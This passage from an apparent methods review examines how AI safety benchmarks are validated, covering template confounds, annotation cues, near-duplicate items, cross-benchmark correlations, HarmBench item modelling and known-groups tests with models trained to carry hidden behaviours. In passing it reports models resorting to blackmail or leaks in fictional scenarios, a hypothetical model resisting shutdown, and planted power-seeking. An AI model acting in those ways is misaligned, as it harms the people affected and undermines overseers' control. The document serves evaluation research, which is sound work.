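Small features of a template, the fixed text around each question, are easier to miss than a multiple-choice format. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, measures sycophancy by having a user object to a model's answer and counting how often the model gives in. It reports that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it (61.75% versus 56.52% on mathematics questions), and it attributes the gap to timing.

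In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noticed that, at the two weakest of SycEval's four strengths, the two templates also differ in whether the objection names an answer. An objection made before the model answers has to name one, while an objection made afterwards only tells the model that it is wrong. Timing and naming therefore change together, and adding questions cannot separate their effects because every question goes into the same templates.

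The auditors wrote the missing version, an objection that comes after the answer and names an alternative. Comparing it with the original late objection isolates the effect of naming an alternative, and comparing it with the early objection isolates the effect of timing. The outcome is the share of final answers that match what the user asserted.

| Model and task | Effect of naming an answer (points) | Effect of objecting first (points) |
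|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

With naming held constant, the published order reverses in three of the five cases. The free-text results for Llama are strong evidence that naming is a cause. Naming an answer added 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two lowest strengths, but only a few points at the two highest, where both original templates already name one.

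The outcome in the table also combines accepting correct suggestions with accepting wrong ones, because the user is sometimes right. For Qwen3-4B in multiple choice, naming an answer raised the acceptance rate for correct suggestions from 13.8% to 42.4%, while the rate for wrong suggestions went from 2.0% to 1.0%. The whole effect of naming on this model was therefore an improvement, but it would have been counted as sycophancy in a single pooled rate. The auditors recommend reporting the two rates separately.

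The second confound is the position of the formatting instruction. On 36 multiple-choice questions, moving it from the objection to the original question raised caving by 19.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.8 points for Qwen3-4B. The drop for Qwen3-4B is not significant by itself, but the difference between the models is ($p = 0.0059$). The instruction's wording also differed slightly between the two positions. In the free-text experiment, the auditors kept the wording the same, and the move lowered caving by 5.1 points for Llama and made no real difference for Qwen3-4B. If one model is sensitive to the position and another is not, a fixed template can determine which of them looks more sycophantic.

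These results come from small open-weight models on a single benchmark, while SycEval tested commercial models, so they can't show how much of SycEval's 5-point gap comes from naming. The method is safer to apply to other tests than the numbers are. A developer who compares two conditions can compare the complete prompts, list every difference, and write a prompt for the missing combination for each difference that isn't supposed to matter.

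### Predicting the label from part of an item

Wording can also give away the right answer. Researchers call these clues annotation artefacts, and the best-known cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For SNLI, a large dataset from 2015, crowdworkers read the caption of a photograph (the premise) and wrote three sentences (hypotheses): one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. By 2018, several groups had shown that a classifier could often predict the label from the hypothesis alone, because the workers had fallen into habits. For example, many of them wrote that somebody was sleeping when they needed a false sentence about people doing things outdoors, and 93% of the hypotheses that contain "Nobody" are false.

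In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the same instructions that crowdworkers had been given. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses was right 72% of the time on the human-written data and 86–96% of the time on the model-written data. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. "Swimming" appears more than 16,000 times in GPT-4's hypotheses, and 92% of the time the hypothesis is false. Checking the items individually would not have exposed this. When Proebsting and Poliak read a sample, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human ones.

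There is also direct evidence that different writers, including different models, can share these habits. A classifier trained on the human-written hypotheses reached 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, compared with 72% on the human-written ones. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did better on other models' sentences than on human ones. These models are older and their output was not filtered, so a current generator with good quality control may produce less biased text.

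### A partial-input test for safety datasets

A developer can run the same kind of test on a safety dataset in a few steps:

1. Choose a part of each item that should not be enough to determine the label. In a multiple-choice test of power-seeking, this could be the options without the scenario.
2. Put near-copies, and items from the same source, into groups. Keep each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, or the classifier can succeed by remembering.
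3. Train a simple classifier on the chosen part and compare its accuracy with chance.
4. Look at the words or features it relies on most.
5. Compare the target models' scores on the items it gets right with their scores on the rest, or rewrite some items without the cue.

The last step matters because a cue may be available without any target model using it. For example, *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with the question hidden. The benchmark creators' reply, *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, reported that their tests in 2021 and 2022 had not suggested that models exploited such cues much, though newer models might differ. It also introduced a version with one true and one false answer, with the two kept similar in format and length where possible.

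Even in that version, surface features help identify the true answer. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a classifier that uses six of them, including length, hedging and whether the answer opens with a negation. It picks out the true answer 68.9% of the time without the question, where chance is 50%. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs brought the classifier close to chance, but the ranking of 14 open-weight models still correlated at 0.915 with the original ranking. The surface features therefore seem to have had little effect on how those models compare.

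A classifier that fails to find a cue gives limited reassurance, since a more capable model may find one. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a filter removed the law exam questions that one model could answer from the options alone, but a stronger model could still answer some of the remaining questions that way. Repeating the test with the strongest models available is therefore sensible. *BenchMarker* (2026) takes a majority vote of three models because any single model's results are noisy.

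Refusal tests need to be interpreted differently, because the wording of a request is legitimately some evidence of whether it is harmful. These tests need to check whether a model or classifier responds to anything besides wording. One way is to use harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Classifiers in *False Sense of Security* (2025) wrongly flagged 40–80% of such requests as malicious. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found that refusal rates on widely reused safety datasets depend heavily on overtly alarming wording.

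If all the harmful requests in a combined dataset come from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, anything that distinguishes the collections also predicts the label. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier used a language model's internal features to identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and the signal it used partly overlapped with the one for harmfulness. Testing on a dataset not used in training shows whether a classifier has learnt to recognise the source.

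The most thorough remedy is to write minimal pairs, two items that differ only in the detail that decides the label. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built six datasets this way because simple word cues reveal the labels in many public datasets. One of their pairs states that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army (true) or the United States Marine Corps (false). The developer could write pairs in which company policy either permits or forbids the assistant to use the administrator's password. A model that avoids passwords on principle would not use it in either case, while one that respects limits on its authority would avoid it only when the policy forbids it.

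Minimal pairs still need the partial-input test. In Wu and Wei's data, a classifier that was given one statement at a time reached an AUROC of 0.85 on facts about people's given names, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The spelling helps because "Gen'ichi" is a more likely given name for Genichi Kawakami than "Angelo".

### Near-copies and shared seed data

Repeated wording also means that a test has fewer distinct items than its length suggests. Golchin and Wetter measured the similarity of every pair of requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. At a similarity threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests had a near-copy. At 0.85, about 89% did, compared with about 6% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. They group requests whose similarity passes the threshold and count each group as one item. No threshold is standard, so they included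 the mathematics problems for comparison, and it makes sense to report a score at several thresholds.

Grouping can change the score as well as its precision. Imagine that 60 of the developer's 900 questions are near-copies of one password scenario and account for 30 of the 39 power-seeking answers, while the other 840 are all different. If the group counts once, with its average of 30/60, the rate is

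$$\frac{0.5 + 9}{841} \approx 1.1\%$$

instead of 4.3%. The lower figure isn't automatically the better one. If assistants in real use often come across stray passwords, that scenario deserves more weight than the others. But the developer should choose the weight, and not leave it to how often the generator repeated itself.

Datasets with different names can also contain near-copies of the same items. AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, have supplied seed data for later datasets, including StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench. A dataset that reuses or adapts old requests can inherit their wording and their gaps, so a model that scores well on both sets may be passing partly the same test twice. Three of Wu and Wei's six datasets use the same harmful requests, and two others use the same facts, so a result that holds in all six has at most three independent sources. Before counting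 agreement between two datasets as evidence, the developer can check where each dataset's items came from, compare every item in one with every item in the other, and recalculate the agreement without the matches.

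## Comparing the score with measures of the same and of other properties

All the checks so far change parts of the developer's own test. A test that passes them may still measure something other than power-seeking, such as a general reluctance to act. To find out, the developer can also give a group of models other tests and correlate the scores. If the test measures power-seeking, its scores should correlate with scores on other tests of power-seeking (convergent evidence) and less with scores on tests of other properties, such as sycophancy or general knowledge (discriminant evidence). Cronbach and Meehl's anxiety test had both kinds of evidence, because it correlated with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class.

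### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a procedure in 1959. They pointed out that every test combines a property with a method, so two tests can agree because they share either one. Their procedure, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, separates these two sources of agreement by measuring each of several properties with each of several methods.

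Suppose the developer tests a large group of models for power-seeking and sycophancy, measuring each property once with multiple-choice questions and once in open conversations that an AI judge scores. The table shows invented correlations across the models, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Power-seeking, multiple choice | Sycophancy, multiple choice | Power-seeking, conversation | Sycophancy, conversation |
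|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Sycophancy, multiple choice | 0.66 | (0.90) | | |
| Power-seeking, conversation | 0.30 | 0.06 | (0.90) | |
| Sycophancy, conversation | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.66 | (0.90) |

The two measures of power-seeking correlate at 0.30, which is weak convergent evidence. Power-seeking and sycophancy correlate at 0.66 when measured by the same method. If the tests were good, the first correlation would be high and clearly above the second.

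A real tendency for power-seeking models to be sycophantic can't explain the 0.66, because the two properties would then also correlate when the developer measured one by multiple choice and the other in conversation. That correlation was only 0.06.

Each score is the sum of a property, a method effect and noise, with variances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the two properties correlate at 0.2. Tests of the same property by different methods therefore correlate at 0.3, tests of different properties by the same method at 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66, and tests that share neither at 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A developer who had only the multiple-choice test of power-seeking would see its reliability of 0.90 but none of these correlations.

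### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

One can look for the same patterns in existing AI benchmarks, although nobody designed them to fill such a matrix. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety. They grouped each benchmark by what its creators said it measured, which gave four capability labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety labels: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour.

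The researchers first removed eight benchmarks whose rankings they could not trust. On four, the best model scored barely higher than the middle-ranked model. On the other four, scores depended on whether a model followed the required answer format. One of these required a one-word answer even when the correct answer was a two-word route, such as "west north", and 47 models got every such question wrong.

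Desai and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. Benchmarks with the same capability label mostly agreed, but those with the same safety label agreed much less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a model that does well on one bias benchmark may do badly on another.

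Among the capability benchmarks, those for reasoning correlated about as strongly with those for knowledge as with one another. The agreement among the reasoning benchmarks is good evidence that they measure something in common, but it doesn't show that they measure reasoning in particular.

Two further analyses tested for effects of method. One used bias benchmarks that give separate scores for gender and race. This is close to Campbell and Fiske's design, with the two kinds of bias as the properties and the benchmarks as the methods. Gender and race scores from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than scores for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. The average difference between the correlations was 0.72, which is very large. The strong correlations within a benchmark might arise because models that are biased about gender are usually biased about race too, but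 that wouldn't explain why gender scores from different benchmarks correlate so weakly.

The other analysis covered the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. It predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they had the same label and whether they had the same score format. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that a program compares with a key, and free answers that an AI judge scores. Format was the better predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for the label, and both coefficients were statistically significant. When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between AI-judged benchmarks and all others, the coefficients were 0.526 for format and −0.058 for the label.

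I̶t is easy to read too much into that last result.

In this comparison, every benchmark with an AI judge tests refusal, and only one refusal benchmark has no judge. It is therefore hard to separate the judge's effect from a real difference between refusing and reasoning using this calculation. The one exception, the multiple-choice part of the SG-Bench benchmark, suggests that format has an effect, because its model rankings are more like those of other multiple-choice tests than those of the judged refusal tests. But choosing the safer of two answers may also be a different behaviour from refusing a request. The gender and race scores and the format experiments on identical items are clearer evidence that method matters.

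### Safety scores that follow general capability

One of the bias scores, BBQ, looks more like a measure of reasoning. For example, it states only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reads carelessly. Other BBQ questions include enough information for a model to answer correctly just by reading carefully.

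BBQ accuracy combines both kinds of question. In the data of Desai and colleagues, its average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Part of that gap arises because the bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that almost any test would correlate weakly with them. But the questions themselves are an independent reason to believe the result. The result matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias measure that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A new model's better score may only reflect improved reading comprehension.

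Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) raised this worry before this study, in *Safetywashing*. They took 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and calculated the weighted sum of scores that best separated 26 chat models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation between the models, and they used it as a capability score. They then correlated it with each safety benchmark, with every safety benchmark scored so that higher meant safer.

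| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (moral knowledge) | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| BBQ, questions with enough information | 0.77 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 |

For comparison, two capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely followed capability, so a developer could raise them by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues used the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety. The negative correlation for sycophancy means that more capable models tended to be more sycophantic.

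Later work has made it harder to give a single verdict on a benchmark, because the result can depend on how the answers are scored. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model must judge whether the record of an agent's actions is safe or unsafe. Across 20 models, balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. When the same answers were scored only by the success rate on safe records, the correlation was 0.16.

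R-Judge's official score, F1, is also flawed because it gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 and outscores five of the 21 models that gave enough valid answers, even though all five were better at telling safe records from unsafe ones.

The correlation with capability also depends on which models are tested. Among 21 models, more capable ones were more likely to resort to blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between capability and safety. After Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the correlation was −0.16. The uncertainty is large enough that the underlying relationship may not have changed, but the first figure was too unreliable to support a general rule.

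A correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety test is bad, because some safety properties probably do improve with capability. For example, a model that misunderstands its instructions can't reliably follow the ones about safety. Random scores would have almost no correlation with capability, so a low correlation isn't a sign of quality either, as Ren and colleagues themselves say.

What the developer can check is whether two safety tests still agree among models of equal capability. If the tests correlate at $r_{xy}$ with each other and at $r_{xc}$ and $r_{yc}$ with capability, the partial correlation is

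$$r_{xy\cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Suppose two tests of power-seeking correlate at 0.60 with each other and each correlates at 0.75 with capability. The partial correlation controlling for capability is (0.60 − 0.5625)/0.4375, or about 0.09, so capability accounts for almost all of their agreement. But if capability makes models less power-seeking, this adjustment also removes some of the differences that the developer wanted to measure.

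### Two favourable cases

Benchmarks for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, do much better on this comparison than bias benchmarks. OR-Bench's average correlation with other over-refusal benchmarks was at least 0.52 higher than its average correlation with any group of capability benchmarks that Desai and colleagues tried. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests also tended to do badly on over-refusal, with an average correlation of −0.42. This is expected from the definitions, because a model can refuse more harmful requests simply by refusing more of everything.

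Some of the agreement among over-refusal benchmarks may come from how they were scored, because the same AI judge scored all of them but none of the capability benchmarks. A shared judge could also contribute to the −0.42 correlation. If it wrongly counts one model's cautious style as refusal, that model scores higher on harmful requests and lower on harmless ones. A second judge gave −0.48, so the result doesn't depend on quirks specific to the first judge.

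For power-seeking, the paired scenarios in which company policy either permits or forbids using the password could provide a similar contrast.

The other favourable case is convergent evidence from two quite different tests. In AgentHarm, a model receives tools and instructions to carry out harmful multi-step tasks. The second test has 50 forbidden requests, each wrapped in three published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the two tests across 19 models. Both tests used graders from OpenAI, but replacing AgentHarm's score with a refusal rate from a Google grader lowered the correlation only to 0.67.

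This is fairly good evidence that both tests measure willingness to comply with harmful requests, though resampling the developers gave a wide interval, from 0.17 to 0.97. It is weak evidence that they measure safety in general, because AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may be why a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, got the best score in the comparison.

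### Small pools of related models

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.02) between how well a model recognised safe records on R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. With only seven models, the correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. When they drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

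Standard formulas indicate roughly how many models a comparison needs. For an observed correlation of 0.30, the approximate 95% interval is as follows.

| Number of models | Interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.59 to 0.86 |
| 20 | −0.16 to 0.66 |
| 53 | 0.03 to 0.53 |

These intervals optimistically assume that the models are unrelated. Models from one company share training data and methods, and some differ only in a setting. In the 18-model comparison, the correlation was 0.02 with every developer included, but ranged from −0.22 to 0.39 depending on which developer was left out. It is therefore sensible to resample whole families of models, as Desai and colleagues did, and to repeat the calculation without each developer in turn.

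Seven versions of the developer's own model would be close to useless for this purpose. Reusing published results would cost less than testing dozens of models on every benchmark. Desai and colleagues released the answers and scores of all 53 models they tested, so a developer could run a new test on the openly available ones and compare the results with those models' published scores on the existing benchmarks.

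### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

The same question arises within a single test, because its items may measure different properties. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure a tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of them, models passed 92–94% of the items on average, which left too little variation to study. Only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 67%, separated the models well, so the study used the answers of 81 models to 398 HarmBench items.

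Simple correlations between items can mislead here, since an easy item and a hard item may correlate weakly even if both measure the same property. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of each item along with the level of each model. In its simplest form, the probability that model $i$ passes item $j$ is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's level on the property and $b_j$ is the item's difficulty. A model at level 1 passes an item of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and one of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. A second version lets some items separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others, and a third adds a minimum chance of passing. A multidimensional version gives each model several levels, one for each property.

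Stewart and colleagues fitted these versions to 80% of the answers and used them to predict the rest. They measured the errors by log-loss, which is lower when a version assigns a higher probability to the actual answers. The version with three dimensions had one dimension for direct requests, one for requests within a longer scenario, and one for requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
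|---|---|---|
| One dimension, main version | 0.470 | 63% |
| One dimension, simplest version | 0.330 | 72% |
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three named dimensions | 0.258 | 77% |

The fair comparison is between 0.322 and 0.258. The main one-dimensional version contains the simplest one as a special case, but it did worse even on the answers used to fit it. The 0.470 is therefore probably due more to a fitting problem than to a property of HarmBench.

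Three dimensions still predicted better in every repetition, and most of the advantage seems to come from copyright. Models' levels on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with their levels on requests within scenarios, but only at 0.451 with their levels on copyright. The weaker correlation makes sense because reproducing a protected text depends partly on having memorised it. Without the copyright items, separating the other two kinds only reduced the log-loss from 0.293 to 0.278. So there is good evidence that copyright differs from the rest, but much weaker evidence that the remaining items measure two properties.

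A second analysis looked for differential item functioning, which occurs when models at the same overall level but from different groups pass an item at different rates. For example, among models that pass 85% of HarmBench, OpenAI's might nearly always pass a particular item while Anthropic's rarely do. Something besides the general tendency to refuse must then affect the answers to that item. Stewart and colleagues sorted the models into three bands by overall level, compared the two companies' models within each band, and found 13 such items. When they instead matched models by their level on the same kind of item, only one remained.

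Perhaps the overall level was a poor basis for matching, because it equated a model that is strict about copyright with one that is strict about weapons. But the new levels come from the same items being tested, so matching on them can also hide real differences between the companies. The audit can't distinguish these explanations. It had 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, so each band had fewer than four Anthropic models on average.

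The pool of 81 also includes near-duplicate models, such as Claude Opus 4 with and without extended reasoning. The audit held back individual answers rather than whole models, so one model's answer could help predict its near-duplicate's. This may make extra dimensions look more useful than they would be for a model from a new developer.

### Composites and single traits

The main objection to all of these comparisons is that some properties are not expected to correlate. Doctors give newborns an Apgar score, which adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. Nobody thinks weak correlations between these signs make the score invalid, because it summarises several things that matter and doesn't measure a single cause behind them. Safety may be similar. If bias, privacy and resistance to jailbreaks are separate problems, low correlations between them are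 not evidence against the tests, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge.

The objection correctly explains why measures of different parts disagree, but not why two measures of the same part do. The gender scores from different bias benchmarks disagreed even though they had the same name and the same target. Gender bias may itself be a composite, but the developer eventually has to name something narrow enough that two good measures of it should agree, because otherwise no result could count against the test.

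The term "sycophancy" covers several behaviours. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, found five ways of measuring it. Some researchers tell the model about the user and check whether its answers shift to suit that user, while others ask "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. Both tests are reasonable, but a model could easily adapt to a user's politics and still keep a correct arithmetic answer when questioned. If scores on the two tests agreed poorly, that would be a reason to give the two behaviours separate names.

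*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) provides the evidence needed to support a measure with several parts. In three studies, 877 people read conversations and rated the chatbot. The ratings formed three groups, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In the second study, the three groups correlated with one another at between 0.26 and 0.61, and a new sample confirmed that three parts fitted the ratings better than one. A factor common to all three accounted for an estimated 61–70% of the variance in total scores, which supports reporting a total as well.

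The common factor may come partly from the study's design. The researchers instructed some of the chatbots to be both agreeable and flattering, so the two traits would have appeared together in these conversations even if they are unrelated elsewhere.

The total can also hide differences between its components. In the second study, people trusted a chatbot less when they found it obsequious (a correlation of −0.26) and more when they found it excited (0.24). The total had almost no relationship with trust (−0.08), so someone who looked only at the total would have concluded that sycophancy doesn't affect trust.

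If a developer claims to measure a single trait, the items should fit one dimension after allowing for difficulty, and different methods of measuring the trait should rank models similarly. There should also be reason to think that one disposition causes the answers, as Borsboom's account of validity requires. If the developer claims to measure a composite, they need to list its parts in advance, explain why each belongs and how much weight it gets, and show that the test measures each one well. The parts don't have to correlate, but the total score should relate to the outcome the developer wants to use it to assess, such as harm in deployment.

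HarmBench works reasonably well as a composite measure of unwanted outputs, provided the total is not taken to measure a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose one model passes all 298 items that are not about copyright and 20 of the 100 that are. Another passes all 100 copyright items and 218 of the rest. Both score 79.9%, but the second fails 80 items on topics such as weapons, hacking and harassment.

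The developer's test of power-seeking has the same problem. Suppose 600 of the 900 questions are about access, 200 about budgets and 100 about shutdown, and the model gives power-seeking answers to 2%, 5% and 17% of them respectively. That makes 12 + 10 + 17 = 39 answers, the same 4.3% as before. If the three parts had equal weights, the score would be 8%, and the model would fail the 5% release limit. A reader who saw only the 4.3% total would also miss that the model resists shutdown in about one scenario in six.

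## Testing the evaluation on models whose behaviour is known

Correlations between tests don't show how power-seeking any of the models is. A developer can get round this by creating a model whose behaviour it knows. Suppose it copies the new model, trains the copy to acquire access and money whenever it can, and gives both versions the same 300 questions. If the original gives power-seeking answers to 4% of them and the copy to 60%, the test can detect power-seeking, at least in a blatant form. If the copy gives such answers to only 5%, the test has failed, however closely its repeated results agree. Psychometricians call this a known-groups test.

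Repetition can't provide this evidence, because the model's power-seeking $P$ and the shared bias $B$ are the same in every test set. In a known-groups test, the generator, judge and format stay the same while the model changes:

$$X_{\text{copy}} - X_{\text{original}} = (P_{\text{copy}} - P_{\text{original}}) + (B_{\text{copy}} - B_{\text{original}}) + \text{noise}$$

If the training changed only the copy's power-seeking, the second bracket is zero and the difference in scores comes from that property. This is close to a direct test of validity in Borsboom's causal sense. But the condition is hard to meet, because the copy may also have become clumsier or more willing to obey any instruction, and a test that measured either of these would also give the two versions different scores. It helps to make a third version with an equally strong change in something else, such as sycophancy. Its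 power-seeking score should stay near 4%.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, ran a known-groups test on SimpleAudit, a tool for comparing models' safety where no labelled benchmark exists. They took ordinary models of three sizes and copies whose internals had been edited to disable refusals, and ran each ten times on eight Norwegian scenarios. With the more capable judges and question-askers, the AUROC for telling ordinary runs from altered ones was between 0.89 and 1.00. They measured repeatability separately, and state that neither result proves that the score reflects safety in Norwegian public services. Two models that an agency might choose between will differ much less than the ordinary and altered models did, so a tool could pass this test and still not be sensitive enough to choose between them.

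### Bloom's ten planted behaviours

Gupta and colleagues also had no right answer to check Bloom against. They chose ten odd behaviours and, for each, wrote a system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before the conversation) to make Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 behave that way. Bloom then generated 50 conversations with the instructed version and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times. The model conducting the conversation and the judge couldn't see the system prompt, so neither could learn from it which version was being tested. The instructed version scored clearly higher for nine of the ten behaviours. Giving Bloom example transcripts as well made no noticeable difference.

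The exception was self-promotion. The scores alone couldn't show whether Bloom had missed a difference between the models or there was none to find. When Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model already promoted itself about as often as the instructed one. Plausibly, the instruction had failed to change the model's behaviour and Bloom was right to find no difference. But the transcripts came from Bloom's own scenarios, which may push any model towards self-promotion. Conversations from another source would be a better check.

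It is therefore sensible to confirm that the groups differ before using them to test an evaluation. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, and verified that every one showed its behaviour more strongly than the untrained model did. They checked this with an automated evaluation that used generated scenarios and an AI classifier. If the developer's test works the same way, it could make the same mistakes, so some of the confirming evidence should come from people reading ordinary conversations.

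Nine successes out of ten are also weak evidence that Bloom measured the particular behaviour it named. Gupta and colleagues compared each instructed model with the ordinary version of the same model. A judge that gave high scores to any strange conversation could have separated most of those pairs. Running all ten evaluations on all ten instructed models would reveal such a judge, because each model should score high on the evaluation for its own behaviour and low on the other nine.

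### Instructed behaviour and learned behaviour

Developers mostly worry about tendencies that arise in training, not ones written into a system prompt. The difference may not matter much for the judge, because if a transcript shows a model using a password without permission, the judge has to recognise this whatever the cause.

Bloom's result is better evidence for its judge than for its scenarios. A model instructed to seek power will probably do so at almost every opportunity, but a learned tendency to seek power may appear only in long tasks, or only when the model is about to fail. Scenarios that bring out the instructed behaviour may therefore never bring out the learned tendency.

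A questionnaire can pass a known-groups test simply because the instructions used to create the groups tell the model how to answer. *MindShift* (2025) tested a personality inventory by adding prompts meant to raise or lower particular traits, and concluded that the inventory is valid for language models. However, *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that such prompts reliably changed how models described themselves but had little effect on their behaviour in tasks, such as how much risk they took.

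Training a model to show the behaviour avoids some of this, but not all. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), training models to follow instructions raised their scores on questionnaires about helpful, considerate values in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the corresponding scores from text the models generated rose in seven and fell in five.

The way a behaviour is trained into a model can also affect how easily tools detect it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared altered models that showed a planted behaviour equally often but had learnt it in different ways. In one pair, both models showed it about 71% of the time, but one had deteriorated so much that it repeated itself in ordinary chat. Tools that look for planted behaviour inside a model tended to work better on the less damaged models. In AuditBench, an AI investigator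 with its best tool identified the behaviour in 58% of attempts overall, but in 87% for one group of models trained on documents describing the behaviour. Both studies concern tools for discovering a hidden behaviour rather than scoring a named one, but they are still a good reason to plant a behaviour in several ways instead of relying on a single altered model.

### Increasing the dose

Comparing two groups shows only whether one scores higher than the other, so a stronger test is to change the property in steps and check whether the score follows. Economists use a similar check when they ask people what they would pay for something with no market price, since people should usually offer more for a larger amount. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied such checks to six language models. The two newest passed every check that could be scored, but diverged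 on a test of convergent validity. Alexander and Kling say that passing shows the answers are coherent but does not show they are correct.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, ran the most informative experiment of this kind on a safety test. The main target was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model that can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan trained versions of it on the same 6,000 medical questions, for the same amount of training, but varied the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice from none to all. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

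The main measure was self-interest, which is close to power-seeking. Its questions tested whether the model declines resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need. Kaplan wrote 30 questions, and another model put each into six different wordings. An AI classifier then labelled every answer as aligned or not. A second set of the same size covered accepting human oversight, and 35 single questions from HarmBench covered refusing harmful requests.

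Before looking for any change, Kaplan ran a "null test" to measure how much the scores differed when nothing had changed. Every version answered every question twice, so the two sets of answers should differ only by chance. Across 40 versions and settings, the self-interest scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% interval excluded zero in two cases, as expected by chance. The test checks reliability, but a classifier with a constant bias would pass it.

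The intervals come from resampling the 30 questions, not the 180 wordings, because answers to the six wordings of a question tend to agree. In some comparisons this agreement tripled the variance, so 180 answers gave about as much information as 60 independent ones. The test could reliably detect a change of about 3 points with reasoning on. Answers varied more with reasoning off, and the smallest detectable change was then between 6.5 and 8 points in the comparisons that Kaplan lists.

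The table shows how the versions trained on harmful advice differed from the version trained only on correct advice. The last row gives the change in a measure of power-seeking taken from the model's internal activations, as a percentage of the change at the highest dose.

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in aligned answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
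| Change in aligned answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
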